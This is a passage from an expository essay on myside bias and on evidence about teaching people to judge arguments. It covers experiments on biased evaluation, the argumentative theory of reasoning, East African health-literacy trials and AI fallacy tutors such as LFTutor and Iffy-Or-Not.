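Afterwards, the students had three minutes to write down their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue. They generally wrote more when they disagreed with the conclusion, and most of what they wrote was an attempt to refute it. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that supporters and opponents of the death penalty just remember different facts about it. Different memories would explain why a supporter thinks of mostly favourable points whichever argument she reads, but not why she thinks of more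 points, or reads more slowly, when she disagrees.

A second experiment used only the argument about executing innocent people, with 85 students who had similar knowledge of the death penalty. Those who disagreed with the argument listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, and those who agreed listed 3.45. Students with strong feelings about the issue rated the opposing argument lowest and wrote the most refutations. They also repeated themselves more. In the first experiment, for example, one student defending adoption by gay couples wrote that they could provide as much care as other couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and money.

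The students in this analysis showed no clear bias on the other two issues: whether courts should be able to sentence murderers under 16 to death, and whether police should randomly check drivers' alcohol levels. They had clear opinions on both, but said they knew less about them than about most of the other issues. People may need some knowledge of a dispute, or some practice at defending their side, before they judge its arguments unfairly.

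### When suspicion is reasonable

If an argument leads to a conclusion that is probably false, it probably contains a mistake. A student who "proves" that 1 equals 2 should look for a division by zero before she doubts arithmetic. Edwards and Smith add that looking for mistakes takes effort, so it makes sense to look hardest where a mistake is most likely. Scientists also check their equipment when an experiment contradicts a well-established principle, but usually move on when the result agrees with it.

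Bayes' rule shows how far this defence goes. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of meeting a convincing but flawed argument for a claim, whether the claim is true or false. If it is true, she also has a 60% chance of meeting a sound argument instead. After she reads a convincing argument for the claim, her beliefs should be:

| Credence in the claim before | Chance that the argument is flawed | Credence in the claim after |
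|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 77% | 31% |

The reader in the last row is right to think the argument probably has a flaw, but she should still become three times as confident in the claim. If she dismisses the argument and stays at 10%, she has overreacted. Suppose she looks for a flaw and has an even chance of finding it if there is one. She should go back to 10% if she finds one and up to 44% if she doesn't.

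So the defence justifies the extra reading time better than it justifies the low ratings. Edwards and Smith's arguments were only two sentences long, which left little room for a hidden mistake. The students were supposed to judge how well the premise supported the conclusion. A supporter of the death penalty can admit that the risk of killing innocent people is a good reason against it and still think the reasons in favour are better.

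The defence becomes circular when someone uses a belief to reject an argument and then treats the rejection as new support for the belief. The reader at 10% may decide that the argument is probably flawed because the claim is improbable. If she later remembers it as another failed argument for the claim and drops to 8%, she has counted her original doubt twice. The defence is also circular if the doubt rests on what the argument disputes. A resident who fears the bridge only because it hums can't use that fear as a reason to distrust the handrail explanation, since the fear already assumes that the hum is a sign of danger.

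Checking only the other side's arguments can also make a bias seem justified. Suppose each side of a debate has ten arguments, four of them flawed. A believer who carefully checks all of the other side's arguments and none of her own will find four flaws on the other side and none on hers. Each decision to check may have been sensible, but the difference reflects where she looked, so she would be wrong to treat it as evidence that her side reasons better.

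Edwards and Smith also point out that the defence assumes people formed their original beliefs reasonably, which they doubt is always true on subjects such as abortion. They add that it can't excuse the students who repeated a counterargument in different words, since saying something twice doesn't make it better evidence.

### Lazy speakers and careful listeners

Many psychologists have treated myside bias as a defect in reasoning, which they take to exist for finding the truth. In *Why do humans reason* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but others may lie or be mistaken. Speakers can persuade listeners who don't trust them by starting from things the listeners already accept and showing what follows. For example, a commuter may ignore a stranger who tells her to take another train,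 but listen if he adds that her usual line has broken down.

On this theory, a speaker should look for arguments for her own side, because arguments for the other side won't help her convince anyone. She also has little reason to polish her arguments. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), explains that it is hard to guess which of many possible objections a listener will raise, so it takes less effort to offer a rough argument and repair it if someone objects. Listeners, however, should reject bad arguments to avoid being misled and accept good ones, even from opponents, to avoid missing useful information. Mercier therefore predicts that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments but "objective and demanding" when they judge other people's.

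Some of his evidence comes from puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. In a group, one person who has the right answer nearly always convinces the rest. When people read an argument for the right answer, those who had been very sure of the wrong one are as likely to change their minds as those who had doubts. But anyone can check this answer by adding two numbers, which isn't possible in most political disputes.

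Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. The source didn't seem to affect their judgements. Mercier and Sperber compare this to a mathematical proof, which is just as convincing to a competent reader if a scoundrel wrote it. The comparison applies only when a listener can check the reasons given. If a campaigner reports a measurement that nobody else has taken, his honesty matters a great deal.

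Mercier also cites the experiments showing that strong arguments persuade interested readers more than weak ones do. A commentary published alongside the 2011 article called that evidence circular, much as O'Keefe had.

Edwards and Smith's results are hard to reconcile with the theory, since objective judges shouldn't have rated opposing arguments half as strong. Mercier explains such apparent bias by proposing that people judge an argument fairly at first and then think of counterarguments, which seem better than they are because nobody is there to answer them. That would explain the longer reading times. But the students' ratings were the same as if they had been biased from the start, and Mercier lists as an open question whether prior beliefs affect even the first evaluation.

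If he is right, people should change their minds more when someone can reply to their objections. But in the experiments with conspiracy believers, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a conversation.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

The theory predicts that people would reject many of their own arguments if they thought somebody else had written them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this with a trick in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). In the first of two experiments, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their answers.

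On one problem, the other participant's answer and explanation were really their own. The screen also told them that they had originally given a different answer. About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument, as did 58% in a second experiment with 174 people. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong:

| Argument the participant had written | Rejected in experiment 1 | Rejected in experiment 2 |
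|---|---|---|
| For a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| For the right answer | 41% | 43% |

In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer to each problem, then had to justify it. Justifying their answers hardly helped. Only 23 of 164 people changed their answer to the problem that would later contain the trick, and they gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. So the improvement at the end probably didn't come just from seeing the problem again.

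Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that the people who missed the trick weren't paying much attention. They had done worse on the problems than the people who noticed it, and the main analysis included only those who missed it. People choosing carelessly between two answers would reject their own about half the time, so the 56% and 58% rejection rates don't show much on their own. The difference between right and wrong arguments is better evidence, because careless choices wouldn't produce it.

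Even that difference could have arisen because each participant in the last phase was choosing mainly between two answers, one right and one wrong, which is easier than choosing from five. A group that saw the same two answers, with their own argument labelled as their own, would have shown how much the label mattered. The problems were also about logic, so the experiment doesn't show that people would judge their own political arguments as fairly if those arguments weren't labelled as theirs.

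### Overrating one's own case

People also overestimate the arguments they haven't yet made. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (2014), Fisher and Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, such as whether God exists and whether the law should allow marijuana. Participants rated themselves quickly, then wrote the best arguments they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again. Among the 95 people in the main analysis, the average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

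The second rating was probably still too high. Other people gave a sample of 36 arguments an average rating of 3.31, while the writers had given themselves 4.03.

The more people cared about the topics, the better they thought they could justify their positions (r = 0.45 before writing and 0.38 afterwards). The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with how much the writers cared (r = 0.12), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Fisher and Keil conclude that caring makes people more confident without improving their arguments. But with only 36 arguments, they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

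Listing pros and cons didn't remove people's overconfidence, and neither did writing about a time when their intuition misled them. In another version, people wrote an argument for the opposing side before they rated themselves. Their ratings still fell, from 4.20 to 3.47, after they argued for their own side. But people who cared more were no longer significantly more confident to begin with. The correlation between caring and initial confidence dropped from 0.45 to 0.16, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test.

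A believer who hears an objection may therefore feel she has a good answer without having worked one out. If the engineer asks her to write it down, she may find she has less to say than she thought.

### Whether intelligence helps

In 2013 psychologists in Canada and the United States reviewed the research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of one's own opinions, and found that intelligence has very little to do with its size. In one set of experiments, people looked for flaws in studies that supported or contradicted their opinions. Those with greater verbal ability gave better criticisms of both, but their bias against the studies that contradicted them was just as large as other participants'.

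In one experiment, researchers hid the purpose by asking each person about only one side. Some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same figure about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students who scored above the median for intelligence as among those below it. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since Americans may hesitate to tell Germany what to do, but this wouldn't explain the similar bias people showed about smoking, alcohol and religion.

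The reviewers think intelligence helps when people know they have to set their opinions aside. In tests of belief bias, the instructions usually tell people to ignore whether the conclusion is true, and more intelligent people do better. Most tests of myside bias give no such instruction. But an instruction isn't always enough. Edwards and Smith's students showed a large bias even though they were told to judge an argument's strength separately from whether they agreed with it.

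Most of this research used university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, so it could have missed a real connection. FORRT's *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to replicate a result from the 2008 paper that contained the car experiment. That paper covered several other biases, so the failure may not involve the car experiment or myside bias.

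More recently, Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024) found in *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity* that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility and favouritism in politics. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer, didn't predict this. These results don't suggest that clever people are fairer. A hostile listener may also misjudge an argument, but hostility and misjudgment are not the same.

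Character could matter more than intelligence, but the evidence conflicts. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, describes research in which people who were more willing to admit they might be wrong showed less bias. Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025), in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, report three studies in which people with more intellectual humility and similar virtues showed *stronger* myside bias but judged the arguments for their own side more accurately.

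The way researchers measure bias could explain part of this conflict. They often compare the ratings people give to each side's arguments. Suppose the best arguments for one side deserve 6 out of 10 and those for the other deserve 4. A careful person who chose the better side for good reasons will rate them 6 and 4 and look biased. Someone who gives everything 5 will look fair, even though both ratings are wrong. But in Edwards and Smith's experiment, supporters and opponents rated the same arguments in opposite ways, so some of them must have been wrong.

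### Who should judge a reply

All this makes a believer a poor judge of whether someone has answered an objection to her belief, a question that also decides whether failed criticism supports a claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer has answered the campaigner's latest objection. She can ask a friend who has always trusted the bridge, or an onlooker who hasn't made up his mind. With suitable numbers, their verdicts might be worth this much:

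| | Trusting friend | Undecided onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "answered" if it was | 95% | 75% |
| Chance of saying "answered" if it wasn't | 80% | 25% |
| Reader's credence after hearing "answered" | 54% | 75% |
| Reader's credence after hearing "not answered" | 20% | 25% |

The friend's approval is weak evidence that the engineer answered well, because she would probably have approved of a bad answer too. But if she admits that the engineer failed, her verdict is slightly stronger evidence than the onlooker's, because it goes against her own side. A debater can therefore learn more from one supporter's disapproval than from many supporters' approval.

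None of these experiments asked believers and undecided people to judge the same exchange, so it is partly a guess that onlookers judge more fairly. Edwards and Smith looked separately at students with moderate opinions. These students' ratings still leaned towards their own side on all 14 arguments, but the link between opinion and rating was statistically significant for only four. An onlooker who leans slightly one way may therefore be fairer than a committed believer without being neutral.

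Onlookers can also be worse judges, because they may know too little to follow the objection or care so little that they go by how confident each speaker sounds. The best judge would be someone who has no opinion yet but needs one, such as a bus company deciding whether to use the bridge.

The engineer has the same problem as her audience, since she already believes the bridge is safe. If she thinks she has completely refuted the campaigner's case, that may be partly because she spent an evening looking for faults in his letter but not in her reply. Before she publishes the reply, she could remove the names from it and the letter and ask the bus company's engineer which is more convincing.

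## Whether judging arguments can be taught

A course in judging arguments works if its students go on to accept more good arguments and fewer bad ones. They should judge arguments for their own side as accurately as they judge everyone else's, and still do so months later, on subjects the course never covered. A course at the town's school that used letters about the bridge would have a poor result if the pupils learned to doubt every letter, or to find faults only in the letters they disliked.

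Large trials show that children can learn to recognise bad reasons for believing a claim, and that most of what they learn lasts at least a year. There is much less evidence that teaching makes people better at recognising good reasons, or fairer to their opponents.

### Lessons about medical treatments

The best evidence comes from Informed Health Choices, a project that teaches children in East Africa to assess claims about medical treatments. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention on the ability* (2017) reports the project's first school trial, in central Uganda, with children aged 10 to 12. Their teachers attended a two-day workshop and gave nine 80-minute lessons in one term, using a textbook with a comic-strip story. The lessons covered 12 ideas. Some were about poor grounds for trusting a treatment, such as one person's experience, its popularity, its high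 price or an expert's opinion alone. Others were about fair tests, which compare similar and large enough groups of people.

The researchers invited a random sample of 170 schools, and 120 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 60 to receive the lessons and 60 to carry on as usual, balancing the two groups by location and by whether the schools were public or private. Assigning whole schools kept the taught children from passing the lessons on to untaught classmates. At the end of term, the children took a multiple-choice test with two questions on each idea.

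The project then ran trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda with 11,344 older students, mostly aged 14 to 16, at 244 secondary schools. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (2023) combines the results. These students had ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas. Both groups of children took their test again a year later, as Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) report for the primary schools, in an article with the same main title as the first, and Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024) for the secondary schools, in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*. These are the shares who passed:

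| Schools | When they took the test | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | End of term | 69% | 27% |
| Primary | A year later | 80% | 52% |
| Secondary | End of term | 58% | 26% |
| Secondary | A year later | 53% | 29% |

At the end of term, secondary students who hadn't had the lessons got 37% of the questions right on average, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. About a third of the teachers at their schools also failed the test. The lessons made a large difference, but 42% of the secondary students who had just had them still failed.

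Nobody knows why the untaught primary children improved so much in a year. Nsangi and colleagues considered practice from the first test, better reading and ordinary schooling, among other explanations, and found none of them likely. Uneven drop-out is a more serious problem for the comparison, because 62% of the taught children took the second test but only 45% of the untaught ones. The taught children scored about 17 points higher out of 100, but the difference would have been about 6 points under the least favourable assumption about who was missing. In the secondary schools, drop-out was almost the same in both groups.

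### From the test to everyday claims

To find out whether students would use the lessons at home as well as in a school test, Chesire and colleagues asked ten randomly chosen students from each secondary school to describe a health claim they had come across in the past week. The students had to say what the claim was based on, judge how reliable it was and decide what to do about it. Among those who correctly identified the claim and its basis, 62% of taught students and 42% of untaught students judged its reliability correctly.

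That comparison isn't fully random, because it leaves out everyone who failed an earlier step, and the lessons affected who failed. If we count everyone who did the exercise, which avoids this problem, about 23% of taught students and 12% of untaught students got every step right. So the lessons roughly doubled the success rate on claims from students' own lives, but most taught students still got at least one step wrong.

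The lessons had less effect on what students decided to do. When asked for their reasons, 84% of taught students and 90% of untaught students cited personal experience, which the lessons had warned them about. Taught students mentioned the reliability of the claim somewhat more often (42% versus 34%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but only a few hundred students in each group got far enough to be counted, so the lessons may have had a small effect that the exercise didn't detect.

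### Better judgement or more doubt

These trials don't show whether the students became better judges or just more suspicious, which is also unclear for games about fake news. Six of the nine ideas in the secondary lessons begin with "Do not assume". A student who learned only that treatments are usually worse than people say could have answered many of the questions correctly.

One measure used in the primary schools could hardly have detected excessive doubt. Nsangi and colleagues asked children what the last claim they had heard was based on and how sure they were that it was true. If a child said the claim was based on an expert's word or someone's experience, only doubt counted as a consistent answer. If the child said it was based on a study that compared treatments, both trust and doubt counted. A child who distrusted everything would therefore have done very well. Children who had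 taken the lessons gave consistent answers more often, by about 8 percentage points.

The children also seem to have learned more than suspicion. Fewer of the taught children said they didn't know how to decide whether a claim was true (25% versus 31%). They also did better on an idea the lessons left out, that someone who recovers after a treatment may not have recovered because of it. The lessons raised the share who got both questions on this idea right by 11 percentage points, about half the average gain for the ideas they were taught.

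Interviews with students and teachers after the secondary school lessons suggest that the lessons risk making students too doubtful. In *Participants' experiences of potential adverse effects of an intervention* (2025), Oxman, Chesire and colleagues quote a student who worried about refusing "a medicine that may be helpful" because the reasons for taking it seemed weak. A teacher described students who came back from hospital with painkillers and asked whether it was all right to take them. A patient who can't check the research is usually right to give a doctor's advice a lot of weight, even though an expert's opinion alone may be a poor basis for a claim about a treatment.

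Some students learned the opposite of what the lessons were meant to teach. One tried toothpaste on pimples after hearing this remedy in class as an example of an unreliable claim. About half the teachers in Chesire and colleagues' survey had seen students rely on such examples at least sometimes. The survey covered only schools that had the lessons, though, so some of these students may have believed the claims already.

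Interviews can't show how common these harms are or whether the lessons caused them, and other researchers have rarely looked for harms. In *Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople's critical thinking about health choices* (2026), Oxman, Cusack and colleagues reviewed 35 reports on teaching people to think critically about health. Only one had compared taught and untaught people on a possible harm. It tested whether a website made people feel pressured to take part in medical decisions, and found no sign that it did.

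### Critical-thinking courses in general

Courses in critical thinking usually have smaller effects than the lessons in Uganda. In 2015 Philip Abrami and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 341 results from studies that used standardised tests of critical thinking. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which would put a typical taught student ahead of about 62% of untaught ones. Courses tended to work better if they included discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring. Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel estimated in a 2016 meta-analysis that students gain about 0.6 standard deviations over their time at university, though some of that may come from growing older.

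At the end of term, the Ugandan primary children who had the lessons scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The test probably explains part of this gap, because the project's researchers wrote both the lessons and the test, and every scored question was about an idea from the lessons. Such a test is a fair way to find out whether children learned those ideas. But a school could get a similar result by teaching pupils that a photograph of a collapsed bridge is weak evidence about their own bridge, then testing them with a photograph of a collapsed dam. The pupils might do well and still be unable to judge the campaigner's load calculations.

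A standardised test is less likely to match the lessons, so it gives better evidence of general skill. But it can miss real learning if it covers things the course didn't. For example, the Ugandan lessons made little difference to national exam results, but those exams were in English, mathematics, science and social studies. Many schools also didn't supply their results.

Students taught by one method, argument mapping, have done well on a test that differed from their coursework. They draw a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons for and against it in boxes underneath, with lines showing what each reason supports or attacks. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a Princeton University seminar in which first-year students spent a term mapping arguments from philosophical texts. The students answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance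 exam before and after the seminar, and improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group.

Some questions in that exam ask what would strengthen an argument and others ask what is wrong with it, so students couldn't raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious of arguments. But Cullen and colleagues didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and those who chose it may have been more eager to improve. They also got a lot of practice and feedback, which might have helped even without the diagrams. The exam also doesn't measure how fairly students treat arguments about their own politics.

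### Teaching fallacies with AI

Few schools can give every student that much individual feedback, but an AI model might. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a tutor that discusses a fallacious passage with a student who thinks it is sound. It uses Socratic questioning, which means asking about the student's reasoning to draw out its weaknesses. If the student gives no evidence, LFTutor asks for some. If the evidence doesn't obviously support the student's point, it questions the assumption that connects them. It argues back directly only when the student's argument is complete but clearly flawed.

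Twenty people debated passages from American presidential debates with LFTutor and with an ordinary AI model instructed to convince them the passage was fallacious. They rated LFTutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 versus 3.35 out of 5) and much better at asking for evidence. But these ratings are opinions of the tutors, and Shi and colleagues do not report testing whether people could recognise a fallacy afterwards or had begun to reject good arguments.

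The design would also make it hard to notice when a sound argument is wrongly rejected. LFTutor starts by assuming that the passage is flawed, and the researchers counted it as a fault when a tutor changed its position. They had a good reason, since AI models often give in to bad arguments. But people disagree about which arguments are fallacies, and a student who defends a passage may sometimes be right. A tutor that never concedes would then teach her to reject a sound argument.

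In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) tested a browser extension that highlights passages that seem to contain one of five fallacies as people read, then suggests searches and questions about them. Eighteen people each read one Reddit discussion with the extension and another without it. In each, they picked the two most dubious passages and wrote a comment on them for future readers. They started more searches with the extension (4.1 versus 2.9 on average), but were about equally satisfied with their comments either way.

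Searching more is a good habit, but the trial didn't test whether people judged arguments better. Its task was to find dubious passages, so it also couldn't measure how often people rejected sound ones. Lim and colleagues asked about a related mistake in interviews, and three of the 18 interviewees said they had dismissed something as false because it contained a fallacy. This is a mistake because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, the handrails explain the hum, but the bridge might still be unsafe.

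The extension may also flag sound arguments as fallacies. Lim and colleagues tested its AI model on several hundred textbook fallacies and 99 statements that contained none, and it identified about 85% of them correctly. But the 99 statements were scientific facts, which are much easier to tell from fallacies than sound arguments are. One participant worried instead that readers would assume anything not highlighted was accurate.

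### When the names become weapons

Learning the names of fallacies gives people more ways to dismiss their opponents, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He recalled telling his mother that experts are often overconfident. He quickly added that she should apply this to everyone, including herself, but she replied that it was great and she would use it all the time.

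A resident who checks only the other side's arguments will find flaws only there. If a course teaches her to notice more flaws, the difference between the two sides will look even larger. Even if she uses every term correctly and each of her criticisms is right, she will be more likely than before to think that only her opponents argue badly.

Research on how people think about bias supports part of this worry. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave people descriptions of several common biases, and most thought they were less prone to them than the average person. In another of their studies, people rated their own qualities and then read about the tendency to rate oneself too highly. Most still insisted that their ratings had been accurate, so reading about the bias hadn't made them see it in themselves. But these studies don't show that learning about biases makes people less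 fair.

The results of the East African trials were more mixed. More than three-quarters of the secondary students who took the lessons said they had used them to challenge their teachers, and even more said they had challenged their parents and friends. Some of these disagreements ended badly, and two students said their parents had beaten them. But students also applied the lessons to things they and their families had always trusted. One no longer wanted the traditional herbs their mother used to give them as medicine. Another was confused because the lessons contradicted their grandmother's belief that a treatment must be reliable if people have long used it.

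None of the trials described here compared how people treat each side's arguments before and after learning the names of fallacies. An experiment could teach the names to a random half of a group, then give everyone sound and unsound arguments for and against their own political views. If the worry is right, the people who were taught the names would reject more of the other side's sound arguments, but no more of their own side's unsound ones.

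If that happened, changing how people use the names might help more than dropping them. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which people read conflicting studies of the death penalty. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. But they became much fairer when the researchers told them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. A teacher could have pupils do the same with fallacies. Before accusing the campaigner of relying on an anecdote, a pupil would have to say whether she would object to the same kind of anecdote in the engineer's letter.
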